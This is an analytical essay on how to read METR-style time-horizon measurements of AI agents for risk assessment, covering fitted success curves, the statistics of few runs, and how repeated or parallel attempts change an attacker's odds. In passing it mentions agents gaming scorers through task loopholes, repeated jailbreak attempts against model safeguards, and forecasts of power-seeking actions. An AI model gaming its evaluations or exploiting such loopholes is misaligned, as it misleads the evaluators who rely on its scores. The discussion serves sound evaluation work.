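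The falling hazard in Hamilton's result does not by itself show that agents become more reliable as they work through a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose that an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its average success rate falls from 100 to 73 percent as task length increases from zero to one hour, but only from 25 to 24 percent as task length increases from 16 to 17 hours. At those longer lengths, the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so the easy ones account for almost every success. The average hazard therefore falls steeply with task length even though the hazard on each task is constant.

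Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any logistic success curve with a slope of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with a k of 1 or less, could come from such a mixture. In one simulation, Zhao gave each task a constant hazard that differed between tasks, and the fitted k was 0.53. A logistic curve has a slope of 1 or less if its 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5.4's 80 percent horizon is well below that limit, so its curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or even rises during each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases, but only under further assumptions.

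One such assumption is that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of it by asking two open models to carry out a series of steps and then a series twice as long. In all four experiments, the models made more mistakes on the shared steps when the series was longer. Much of the increase came from the longer lists of inputs in the prompt, and the task was artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to METR's tasks. But the result is a reason to doubt the assumption.

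This affects what someone may infer from the horizon at a given level, but not its calculated value, because the formulas need only the success rate at each task length. A k below 1 is weak evidence that an agent will keep going safely once it has survived the first few hours.

### Typical and marginal success

The mixture of easy and hard tasks also gives "an 80 percent chance on a one-hour task" two reasonable meanings. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, re-analysed METR's results with a model in which a task's difficulty partly rises with human time and partly varies at random. The phrase can refer to typical success, which is the agent's chance on a one-hour task of average difficulty for that length, or to marginal success, which is its average chance over all one-hour tasks and therefore its chance on one picked at random.

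Suppose half the tasks of each length are easy and half are hard. The odds of success are 16 times as high on an easy task as on a task of average difficulty, and one-sixteenth as high on a hard one.

| Typical success | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Marginal success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 98 percent | 20 percent | 59 percent |
| 50 percent | 94 percent | 6 percent | 50 percent |
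| 20 percent | 80 percent | 1.5 percent | 41 percent |
| 10 percent | 64 percent | 0.7 percent | 32 percent |

When typical success is 80 percent, the success rate on an easy task can be at most 20 points higher, while the rate on a hard one can be up to 80 points lower, so the average falls below 80 percent. These limits are reversed when typical success is 20 percent, so the average rises above it. At 50 percent the gains and losses cancel out.

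The same holds for any spread of difficulty that is symmetrical in this sense. Let z be the logarithm of the odds of success on a task of a given length and average difficulty, let u be the amount by which a particular task of that length shifts z, and let s(z) be the success rate at z. Typical success is s(z), and marginal success is the average of s(z + u) over all tasks of that length. For each task with a shift of u there is another with a shift of −u, and the average of s(z + u) and s(z − u) is always closer to 50 percent than s(z) is, unless z or u is zero. The marginal success curve is therefore flatter than the typical one and crosses it at the 50 percent horizon.

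Below 50 percent, marginal horizons are longer than typical ones. At the typical 20 percent horizon, for example, marginal success is still above 20 percent, so it falls to 20 percent only on longer tasks. Above 50 percent, marginal horizons are shorter, because marginal success at the typical horizon is already below the chosen level. The two horizons differ by the same factor at levels equally far from 50 percent, so if the marginal 80 percent horizon is a tenth of the typical one, the marginal 20 percent horizon is ten times the typical one. In that case, the factor at 10 percent would be nearly 40 if the marginal curve is also roughly logistic.

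Moss found that typical 80 percent horizons were about ten times as long as marginal ones, although the ratio varied between agents. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal horizon was 0.8 minutes, a factor of 26. Moss first took METR's published horizons to be roughly typical ones and concluded that they overstated what agents could do at 80 percent by about a factor of ten.

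In the discussion below Moss's article, people who work with METR objected that its horizons are closer to marginal. METR fits its curve to all the runs, on easy and hard tasks alike, without estimating the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, so the variation in difficulty has already flattened the curve. Moss withdrew the description of METR's horizons as typical, but doubted that they were marginal either, because METR does not explicitly average over the random part of the difficulty.

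METR's objection seems right in substance, and other figures from the discussion support it. For the newest agent in Moss's original analysis, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, the typical 80 percent horizon was around 110 minutes and the marginal one about 5 minutes, while METR's was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, in which the marginal 80 percent horizons of recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician guessed that Moss had overestimated how much difficulty varies, because Moss's model counts errors in METR's estimated human times as differences in difficulty.

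An assessor therefore shouldn't divide METR's 80 percent horizon by ten, or multiply a 10 percent horizon calculated from METR's figures by 40, because METR's curve already includes at least some of the variation these adjustments would correct for. The safest reading of the 106 hours for GPT-5.4 is that the agent would complete about a tenth of its attempts at randomly chosen 106-hour tasks, if METR's curve holds at that length.

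Whether such an average is useful depends on the threat model. An attacker who can choose among many targets will look for the easy ones and could do much better than the average. For a harm that requires one particular task, the average can be badly wrong. In the example above, a marginal success rate of 41 percent combines 80 percent on the easy tasks with 1.5 percent on the hard ones.

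## Checking whether the data support the chosen level

The formulas give a horizon at any success-rate level, even where the tests provide no evidence, so an assessor has to check how well the data determine the success curve at the chosen level. Small errors in the success rate change the horizon more towards the ends of the curve. With GPT-5.4's slope, underestimating the success rate by one percentage point changes the 50 percent horizon by about 5 percent, the 80 percent horizon by 9 percent and the 10 percent horizon by 17 percent. Mistaking a 1 percent success rate for 2 percent changes the horizon by a factor of two and a half.

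### Easy tasks, broken tasks and noisy human times

At levels of 80 percent and above, the horizon depends heavily on a few failures at tasks the agent should find easy. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable, so results that are very unlikely under the curve strongly affect the fit. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9 percent success counts ten times as heavily as one where it predicts 50 percent, so failures on very short tasks make the whole curve shallower.

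Alexander Barry measured the effect for METR in March 2026 by refitting the curve after changing Claude Opus 4.6's result to a success on every task that takes a person less than 15 minutes. Although the altered results are strictly better than the real ones, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours. The 10 percent horizon calculated from these figures falls from 481 hours to about 100, so roughly four-fifths of it came from failures on those short tasks.

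Barry also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. Some assume that an agent always has a small chance of failing, some give less weight to surprising results, and some average the success rates of tasks of similar length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. METR's published figures may therefore overstate 50 percent horizons and understate 80 percent horizons.

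Barry compared the fits by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the agent's results on it from the rest. The logistic curve predicted best when all agents shared one slope, which suggests that estimating a slope for each agent adds more noise than information. If agents share a slope, their ranking is the same at every success-rate level, and GPT-5.4's apparent lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10 percent disappears.

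Broken tasks also distort the horizon most at high success-rate levels. Suppose faults make 5 percent of tasks at every length impossible to pass. A measured success rate of 80 percent then corresponds to 84 percent on the working tasks. With GPT-5.4's slope, an 80 percent horizon read directly from the measured rates would be about a third too short, a 50 percent horizon 13 percent too short, and a 10 percent horizon 7 percent too short.

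Tasks that an agent can pass by cheating have the opposite effect. If 5 percent of tasks have such a loophole, a measured success rate of 10 percent means the agent succeeds on only 5.3 percent of the others, and the 10 percent horizon is two and a half times too long. At low success-rate levels, METR's checks for gamed runs matter more than finding the last few impossible tasks, because a few false successes could make up most of the evidence.

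Human times are another source of error. Barry estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length, and that 80 percent of the lengths researchers estimate without a timed attempt are within a factor of four of the true length. Some tasks rated as short are therefore actually long, and agents' failures on them lower the 80 percent horizon. The longest ratings are probably overestimates, as extreme values in noisy data usually are, which raises the 50 percent horizons of the strongest agents.

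Nobody can remove this noise from the data, so Barry added more of it in simulations, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50 percent horizon by 36 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by 9 percent. The correction is very uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect on the 50 percent horizon and sometimes more than doubled it. Barry could not rule out a true reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 percent. A cruder test, which capped every task's length at eight hours, lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by 10 to 15 percent.

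The choice of tasks mattered too. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent. Almost all the drop came from a few public machine-learning research problems, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry thinks the result shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon, and considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice in the analysis.

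The table shows how some of these changes affect Opus 4.6's horizons. The first two columns give results from Barry or METR, and the last is calculated from those results using the formulas for the logistic and Weibull curves.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Calculated 10 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's published fit | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 481 hours |
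| Failures under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 hours | just over 2 hours | about 100 hours |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes | about 130 hours |
| Same correction, private tasks only | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 1 minute | about 74 hours |
| Same correction, Weibull curve | 6 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 14 minutes | about 42 hours |

Across these analyses, the 50 and 80 percent horizons vary by about a factor of two, and the 10 percent horizon varies by a factor of eleven. The published fit puts the 10 percent horizon at 481 hours, and all the alternatives give a lower figure. Using the highest of several defensible figures may be right for a cautious assessment, but the assessor should state that it is the highest.

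Some corrections lengthen horizons. METR averages only the human attempts that succeeded, and people who gave up might have needed much longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, a correction that Barry had listed but not made. Uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14 percent, but if every human time were off in the same direction by about as much as individuals differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Using more tasks averages out random errors in human times but does not reduce a systematic error like this.

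### Where the tasks run out

At success levels below 50 percent, the main problem is that a strong agent's horizon is longer than the longest tasks. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, but had measured human times for only five of them. Five of the 228 tasks in the enlarged collection took 16 hours or more, and none took over 30.

An assessor can check how low a success rate the data cover by putting the length of the longest tasks into the formula for the success curve. The table shows the results for four agents, using METR's published horizons.

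| Agent | Predicted success at 16 hours | Predicted success at 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 percent | 3 percent |
| GPT-5 | 17 percent | 11 percent |
| GPT-5.4 | 32 percent | 22 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 percent | 37 percent |

Horizons at levels below the right-hand figure are entirely extrapolated, and those at levels between the two figures depend on about five tasks. In March 2025, METR's tasks were long enough to include the 10 percent horizon of the best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about eight and a half hours. A year later, METR had more tasks, but agents had improved faster than the collection had grown, and Opus 4.6 failed too few of the tasks to locate even its 30 percent horizon.

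The actual results show the same shortage of failures. Cotra counted 19 software tasks with an estimated length of over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. This is good evidence that it sometimes succeeds at tasks longer than a working day, but only weak evidence of the length at which its success rate falls to 10 percent.

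The shortage reached the 50 percent level with Claude Mythos Preview. In spring 2026, METR put the model's 50 percent horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. An estimate of "at least 16 hours" is still useful in a risk argument if the dangerous task length is ten hours, but it can't settle an argument about 40-hour tasks. Lee (2026) had already warned in April, in the subtitle of *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete.

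The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 extend the range, but they help most at success rates of 50 percent and above. If an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and the same slope as GPT-5.4, its 10 percent horizon is about 750 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. METR would need tasks of about that length to measure that horizon directly.

Human times are also a problem again for the new tasks, because according to Faisal they are mostly estimates. If these are as accurate as the ones Barry checked, a task rated at 40 hours could easily be a 10-hour task or a 160-hour one. They may well be less accurate, because Barry could check estimates only for tasks that someone had also completed under timed conditions, and few people have completed the longest tasks that way.

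### What a few runs can show

Suppose an agent fails a task in every one of n independent runs. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper limit on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Six failures in six runs are consistent with success rates of up to 39 percent, and eight failures in eight runs are consistent with rates of up to 31 percent. An agent with a true success rate of 10 percent fails all six runs 53 percent of the time, and all eight 43 percent of the time. METR's usual six to eight runs therefore cannot show that an agent's chance of succeeding at a particular task is below 10 percent.

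Ruling out a 10 percent success rate on a task takes 29 failures in a row, and ruling out 1 percent takes 299. AISI put the cost of a long run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at $85, so these tests would cost about $2,500 and $25,000 per task. The same arithmetic applies to high levels. Showing that an agent's success rate on a task is above 80 percent takes 14 successes in a row, and showing that it is above 99 percent takes 299.

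METR combines results from many tasks and never intended the few runs of each task to establish that task's success rate, so a shortage of runs on one task matters less. If an agent failed all six runs on each of 30 tasks of similar length, and all 180 runs were independent, its average success rate on such tasks would probably be below 1.7 percent. But runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. If they always did, the 180 runs would provide only as much information as 30 independent runs, and the upper limit would be 9.5 percent. For the five tasks of 16 hours or more, six failures on each would give an upper limit between 9.5 and 45 percent, depending on how strongly the outcomes of runs on the same task were correlated.

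Adding tasks is therefore usually better than adding runs for estimating an average. If a threat model involves one particular task, more runs of that task are more useful, because a low average may hide a task that the agent solves every time.

Fitting a curve also pools results from tasks of other lengths. This makes the estimate more precise if difficulty rises with human time as the curve assumes, and if the tasks at each length are a fair sample of those that matter. Beyond the longest tasks tested, only the assumed relationship between difficulty and human time supports the estimate.

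### A bend in the curve

Drew Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis. They started with Barry's best-performing fit, the logistic curve with one slope for all agents, in which each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Their Model 1 drops this rule by replacing the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that can rise faster in some places than in others but never falls. It uses the same curve for all 26 AI systems, which pools enough data to show a bend. Barry had tried a separate flexible curve for each agent, with no gain in accuracy.

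Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty, which varies around the shared curve. Tasks from the same family tend to be similar in difficulty, and runs of the same task can agree more often than independent runs would. The model averages over this variation to get the success rate at each length, so its horizons are marginal.

Both models' success rates are flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A horizon in that range is hard to estimate precisely because a slight change in the success rate moves it a long way. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes is inside the range, and its 50 percent horizon is well outside.

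Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results of each group from the other four. Both models predicted better on average than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from agents with 50 percent horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these agents' new horizons fell outside METR's 95 percent intervals. For the strongest agents, the new curves nearly matched the old ones.

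The gain was also mainly at success rates above 40 percent. The reanalysis is therefore a good reason to correct the horizons of older, weaker agents, but it does little to help estimate a 10 percent horizon for a current one. It does show that the curve can bend unexpectedly within the tested range, where there are plenty of tasks to reveal it. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the curve could also have flat or steep stretches for tasks of more than 30 hours. A flat stretch there would make a 10 percent horizon much longer than the formula gives, and a steep one much shorter.

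### Estimating rare successes

Researchers have tried to estimate low success rates without waiting for full successes. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024), from Google DeepMind, uses tasks that an AI system might need to complete to spread and sustain itself, and divides them into milestones. The evaluators estimate the agent's chance of passing each milestone when the earlier ones are already complete, then multiply these chances to estimate its success rate on the whole task.

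Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each 30 percent of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.81 percent, and 80 full runs would have a 52 percent chance of producing no successes. If the evaluators instead do 20 shorter runs on each milestone, they can expect about six successes per milestone, which is enough for a rough estimate of the product of the four pass rates.

Phuong and colleagues used a second method, in which a human expert picked the best of several actions the agent suggested at each step. They then reduced the estimated success rate to account for the expert's help.

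The milestone and expert methods both tend to underestimate agents' success rates. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared their estimates with actual success rates. The milestone method underestimated the rate on many realistic tasks. The expert method underestimated it on every task, and by more, because its allowance for the expert's help was wrong. An underestimate is the more dangerous error when the purpose is to rule out a threat. The milestone method probably underestimates partly because it fixes a route in advance, while an agent working freely may find another. A high milestone estimate is therefore more informative than a low one.

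In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to predict whether a model would do something harmful after answering many more queries. For each test query, they estimated the chance of the harmful behaviour, which may be too small for the behaviour to appear in a few samples. The largest of these chances grows in a regular way as the number of queries rises, so the researchers could extrapolate it. Their forecasts held for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours including helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions.

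If each query stands for a target, this resembles the position of an attacker who can try many targets and needs only the most vulnerable one. The method is harder to apply to agents. For a short answer, researchers can compute a tiny probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. But an agent can complete a long task through countless sequences of actions, so researchers have to estimate its chance of success from repeated runs, and the 3/n limit applies again. The forecast also assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, which is false if an attacker deliberately looks for weak targets.

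For many threat models, testing tasks of the length that matters is easier than estimating a horizon. If the concern is that an agent might complete a 40-hour attack one time in ten, evaluators could build ten such tasks and run each 30 times. At $85 a run, this would cost about $25,500, plus the considerable cost of building the tasks. Thirty failures on a task would put the agent's success rate on that task below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, and several successes would confirm the danger. Neither result would depend on the fitted curve's slope, its shape beyond the data, or the agent's mistakes on one-minute tasks.

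## Allowing for repeated and parallel attempts

If tries are independent, an attacker with ten of them needs a success rate of only 6.7 percent per try for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Any argument for choosing a low success-rate level because the attacker can try many times relies on this independence. Repeated tries at the same task usually aren't independent, because an agent that lacks necessary knowledge on its first run will probably lack it on the tenth.

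The correlation between runs measures how far they depart from independent attempts at equally hard tasks. If an agent runs twice on each of many tasks, the correlation is the second run's success rate after a first success minus its success rate after a first failure. If those rates are 70 and 30 percent, the correlation is 0.4. It is zero for independent runs on equally hard tasks, and one if both runs on a task always have the same outcome.

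Two measures describe sets of runs. Any-of-k success, often written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds. All-of-k success, or pass^k, is the chance that all of them do. (This k is a number of attempts and has nothing to do with the k of the Weibull curve.)

### One success curve, two very different attackers

In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a 50 percent horizon of 162 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 30 minutes. These figures give a slope of 0.82.

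If all tasks of the same length are equally hard and runs are independent, the success-rate level for ten tries is 6.7 percent. That means odds of 13.9 to 1 against success, so the horizon is 162 × 13.9^(1/0.82) minutes, or about 66.5 hours.

Now suppose that the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. It always solves half of the 162-minute tasks, and ten tries don't help it solve the rest, so the horizon for at least one success stays at 162 minutes. METR would publish the same success curve in both cases, because the curve depends only on the average success rate at each task length.

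The all-of-ten horizon varies just as much. If runs are independent, an even chance that all ten succeed requires each to succeed 93.3 percent of the time, which shortens the horizon to under seven minutes. If each task is always or never solved, the horizon is again 162 minutes.

Treating attempts as independent favours the attacker most. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when runs share some condition, such as the difficulty of the task, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is no higher than the formula for independent tries gives, and the chance that all k succeed is no lower. For example, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on half of its tasks and 10 percent on the rest averages 50 percent. With two tries, it succeeds at least once on 99 percent of the first half and 19 percent of the second, an average of 59 percent, whereas the formula gives 75 percent.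 The second try adds less than it would if tries were independent, because the first usually succeeds on the easy tasks and both usually fail on the hard ones. An attacker who changes approach after each failure may do better, and the proof does not cover that case.

### How often runs of the same task agree

Real agents fall between the two cases of independent attempts and attempts that always give the same result. Near its 50 percent horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's tasks and never solved another third. If it has an even chance on each of the rest, its success rate on a second try at the same task is 83 percent after a success and 17 percent after a failure, so the correlation between tries is about 0.67. Ten tries at a randomly chosen task would then have a 67 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 99.9 percent for independent tries at a 50 percent success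 rate.

GPT-5 may be able to solve the tasks it never solved. If its true success rate on each of them were 5 percent, it would still fail most of them six times in a row, but it would solve 40 percent of them at least once in ten tries. The chance of at least one success would then be 80 percent instead of 67.

The pattern holds for other agents in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 percent of agent-task pairs, the agent's runs either all succeeded or all failed. A success curve with independent runs predicts about 60 percent. Even 60 percent is high, because many tasks are so much shorter or longer than an agent's horizon that the agent would nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

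Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured agreement on a larger scale in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). They ran agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The table compares the results for two of their agents with the results expected from independent runs on equally hard tasks.

| Agent | One run | At least one of five, measured | At least one of five, if independent | All five, measured | All five, if independent |
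|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4 percent | 52.9 percent | 88 percent | 15.5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5 percent | 76.2 percent | 99 percent | 49.1 percent | 10 percent |

Bjarnason and colleagues also found that two runs of the same task usually diverge within the first few percent of their text. Runs can therefore look quite different and still tend to succeed or fail together, so an evaluator can't show that runs are independent by checking that the agent tries different things.

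Other benchmarks give a wide range of correlations. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) found values from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model, on GAIA, a set of multi-step assistant tasks. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in artificial worlds, reports that its two leading agents succeeded on a repeat run 85 percent of the time after a first success and 30 percent after a first failure. For two cheaper agents, the rates were 70 and 6 percent.

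These benchmark-wide figures somewhat overstate the correlation that matters for a horizon. A benchmark mixes short tasks with long ones, and runs agree partly because the short ones are easy. The success curve already accounts for task length. METR's result for GPT-5 is better evidence because it compares tasks of similar length.

The correlation between attempts also depends on why agents fail. In a pilot experiment, Zhao gave a model 50 versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle that differed only in how the discs were labelled. Because the versions were equally hard, the correlation between runs was 0.01. Repeated attempts are close to independent in such cases.

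The gain from repeated attempts also differs between agents. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning in data analysis, reports ten attempts at each of 45 tasks by three models. On tasks with yes-or-no answers, GPT-6 Astra's any-of-k and all-of-k success stayed close together, so extra attempts hardly mattered. With five attempts, the weaker GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 came close to Astra's any-of-k success, while their all-of-k success fell. Lucky guesses probably explain part of this, since random guessing on a yes-or-no question has a 97 percent chance of being right at least once in five tries. But cheap models may well gain more from repetition than strong ones, and an attacker can afford to run them more often.

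The more reliable of two agents can be the less dangerous one when many attempts are possible. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, two agents attempted each of 25 tasks eight times. Opus solved six tasks on every attempt, while Gemini solved none that consistently. However, Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once, compared with 17 for Opus. This two-task difference could easily be due to chance, but the example still shows why an evaluator should publish the number of successes on each task as well as the average.

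### Horizons for ten tries

Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs in November 2026 can be used to estimate where an agent lies between 162 minutes and 66.5 hours. The analysis assumes that each task has a fixed difficulty for the agent, that runs are independent apart from this shared difficulty, and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. It also assumes a particular mathematical form for how the success rate on a task of given difficulty falls with length. Under these assumptions, the horizon for k successes in k runs is the horizon for one run divided by k^θ. The exponent θ is zero if repeated runs always give the same result, and it increases as their results differ more.

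Zhao estimated θ by comparing how often one run succeeds with how often two runs of the same task both succeed. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate was 0.24 on METR's original tasks (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.57) and 0.52 on the enlarged collection (0.27 to 0.85). Estimates for other leading agents ranged from 0.27 to 0.74.

The same exponent gives the chance of at least one success. For two runs, that chance is twice the chance that one run succeeds, minus the chance that both do. With a θ of 0.52, a second try at a 162-minute task raises GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's chance from 50 to 57 percent, compared with 75 percent for independent runs. For k runs the calculation continues in the same way, alternately adding and subtracting the chances for larger groups of runs:

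P = Σ (−1)^(j+1) × C(k, j) × S(j^θ × t), summed over j from 1 to k

S is the single-run success curve, t is the human time, and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs from k. The table applies the formula to a curve with a 162-minute horizon and a slope of 0.82. Its last column gives the single-run success rate at the horizon for at least one success in ten runs. An assessor should use that rate as the success-rate level when allowing for ten tries at one task.

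| Assumption about runs | 50 percent horizon for all of ten | 50 percent horizon for at least one of ten | Equivalent single-run level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, tasks equally hard | 7 minutes | 66.5 hours | 6.7 percent |
| θ = 0.52 (enlarged collection) | 49 minutes | 6 hours | 34 percent |
| θ = 0.24 (original collection) | 1 hour 33 minutes | 3 hours 56 minutes | 42 percent |
| Always or never solved | 2 hours 42 minutes | 2 hours 42 minutes | 50 percent |

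On these estimates, ten tries at one task lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.2, not 25. Even with the weakest agreement that Zhao's model allows for this curve, the any-of-ten horizon is only 14.5 hours, which corresponds to a success-rate level of 20 percent. A level of 6.7 percent therefore looks far too low for ten tries at a single task.

A simpler measurement supports the same conclusion. Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría, in the preprint *The reliability gap* (2026), fitted curves to the chance that all four runs at a task succeed. The 50 percent horizons from these curves were on average 2.33 times shorter than the single-run horizons on METR's original tasks and 2.39 times shorter on the enlarged collection. At a slope of 0.82, they would be 7.6 times shorter if runs on equally hard tasks were independent, and no shorter if all four runs always had the same outcome.

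Zhao's assumptions have been partly tested. Runs launched together might agree because they share a technical fault, which an attacker could avoid by trying again later. Zhao compared runs launched together with runs launched at different times and found no sign of this, but simulations showed that the test would usually miss an extra correlation of 0.1. Estimating θ from three runs instead of two made a significant difference for only one of the 15 results for leading agents. Correcting for errors in human times lowered the median θ for these agents from 0.52 to 0.43 on the enlarged collection. The lower value would make extra tries even less useful, but Zhao warns that the correction may be too large. Calculating any-of-k success does not require the further assumption needed to interpret θ as evidence about hazards within a task.

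An evaluator who has the individual runs can avoid most of these assumptions for small numbers of tries. If an agent succeeded in c of m runs on a task, the chance that k runs chosen from those m include a success is

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

If one of six runs succeeds, the estimated chance that at least one of three tries succeeds is 50 percent. The evaluator calculates this chance for each task and then fits a success curve to the results. The any-of-k horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Averaging the success rates first and then applying the formula for independent tries brings back the error. METR usually runs each task six times, so the method can't go beyond six tries.

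### Hundreds of tries at one task

For larger numbers of tries, the result depends on how many tasks are nearly but not quite impossible. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the software bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one try and 56 percent with 250. If every bug had been equally hard, five independent tries would have solved 58 percent.

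A model that almost always fails at a task may still succeed if it gets many tries. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 percent of a set of competitive programming problems with one try per problem, and 7.1 percent with 10,000. Six or eight runs of each problem would have missed nearly all of that ability. Extra tries help only if someone can recognise a success or if the success takes effect by itself, as a working exploit does.

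Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* why the gains come so slowly. On a task with success rate p, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Averaged over many tasks, the failure rate often shrinks only as a power law, roughly in proportion to k^(−b). If b is 0.3, halving the failures takes ten times as many tries. Easy tasks are soon solved, so the remaining failures come from tasks with tiny success rates. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law exactly when the number of tasks with success rates near zero follows a matching power law.

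This held in tests on mathematics problems and on attempts to get round models' safeguards, except with Llama 3 8B Instruct. Every harmful prompt eventually worked on that model within the number of tries allowed, so the attacks' failure rate fell faster than any power law. Repeated attempts therefore helped an attacker much more against it than against the other models.

Zhao's model and a power law give very different answers for a thousand tries. At a task length that gives a 50 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries, Zhao's model with a θ of 0.52 gives only about a 60 percent chance in a thousand tries, while a power law with a b of 0.3 gives 87 percent. METR's six to eight runs per task are too few to show which is closer, because both depend on success rates far below what so few runs can detect. If a threat model involves hundreds of tries at one target, it is safer to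 run hundreds of tries on a few relevant tasks than to calculate a horizon.

### Trying different agents

An attacker can also try several models, which may fail on different tasks. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR constructed a composite agent that performs as well on each task as the best agent METR had tested on that task. The composite's 50 percent horizon was about 10 hours, 3.7 times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. When METR left out seven tasks it considered faulty, the composite's horizon rose to 15 hours 35 minutes, 4.5 times GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon on the same tasks.

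METR built the composite to check that its tasks were hard enough to measure longer horizons, not to model an attacker, and warns that the resulting figure is much too high for a real agent. The composite uses the luckiest agent on each task, chosen after the results are known, and some of its successes may come from agents gaming the scorer. METR doubts that anyone could build a composite agent nearly this good if it had only one attempt per task.

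An attacker who can recognise a success doesn't need to know in advance which model will work, so the composite is more relevant to repeated attempts than to ordinary use. It suggests that switching models may add more than rerunning the best one, though selection and gamed runs could account for much of the gain. But 10 hours is still far below the 66.5 hours expected from ten tries with a single model if the tries were independent.

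### One target or many

All these corrections apply to an attacker who must succeed at one particular task. The situation is different for an attacker who can choose among many targets, because each new target may be an easy one.

Suppose an agent always succeeds against a tenth of all targets and never against the rest, so its average success rate is 10 percent. Ten tries at one randomly chosen target have a 10 percent chance of at least one success, the same as one try. One try at each of ten randomly chosen targets has a 65 percent chance of at least one success, which is the result given by the formula for independent tries.

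The two cases therefore need different calculations. For repeated tries at one fixed target of unknown difficulty, the chance of success is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over the tasks the target might resemble, where pᵢ is the success rate on task i. For one try at each of k unrelated targets, it is 1 − (1 − S)^k, where S is the average success rate. In the second case, the correlation between runs of the same task doesn't matter, so the low success-rate levels derived by assuming independent tries are correct. For ten such targets, the relevant horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 66.5 hours, as long as its success curve holds at that length.

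The 1 to 10 percent levels for a one-off harm, where failed attempts use few resources and go unnoticed, thus suit an attacker with about 7 to 70 separate targets. An assessor should use a much higher level for the same number of tries at a single target. Based on Zhao's estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that level would be about 34 to 42 percent for ten tries.

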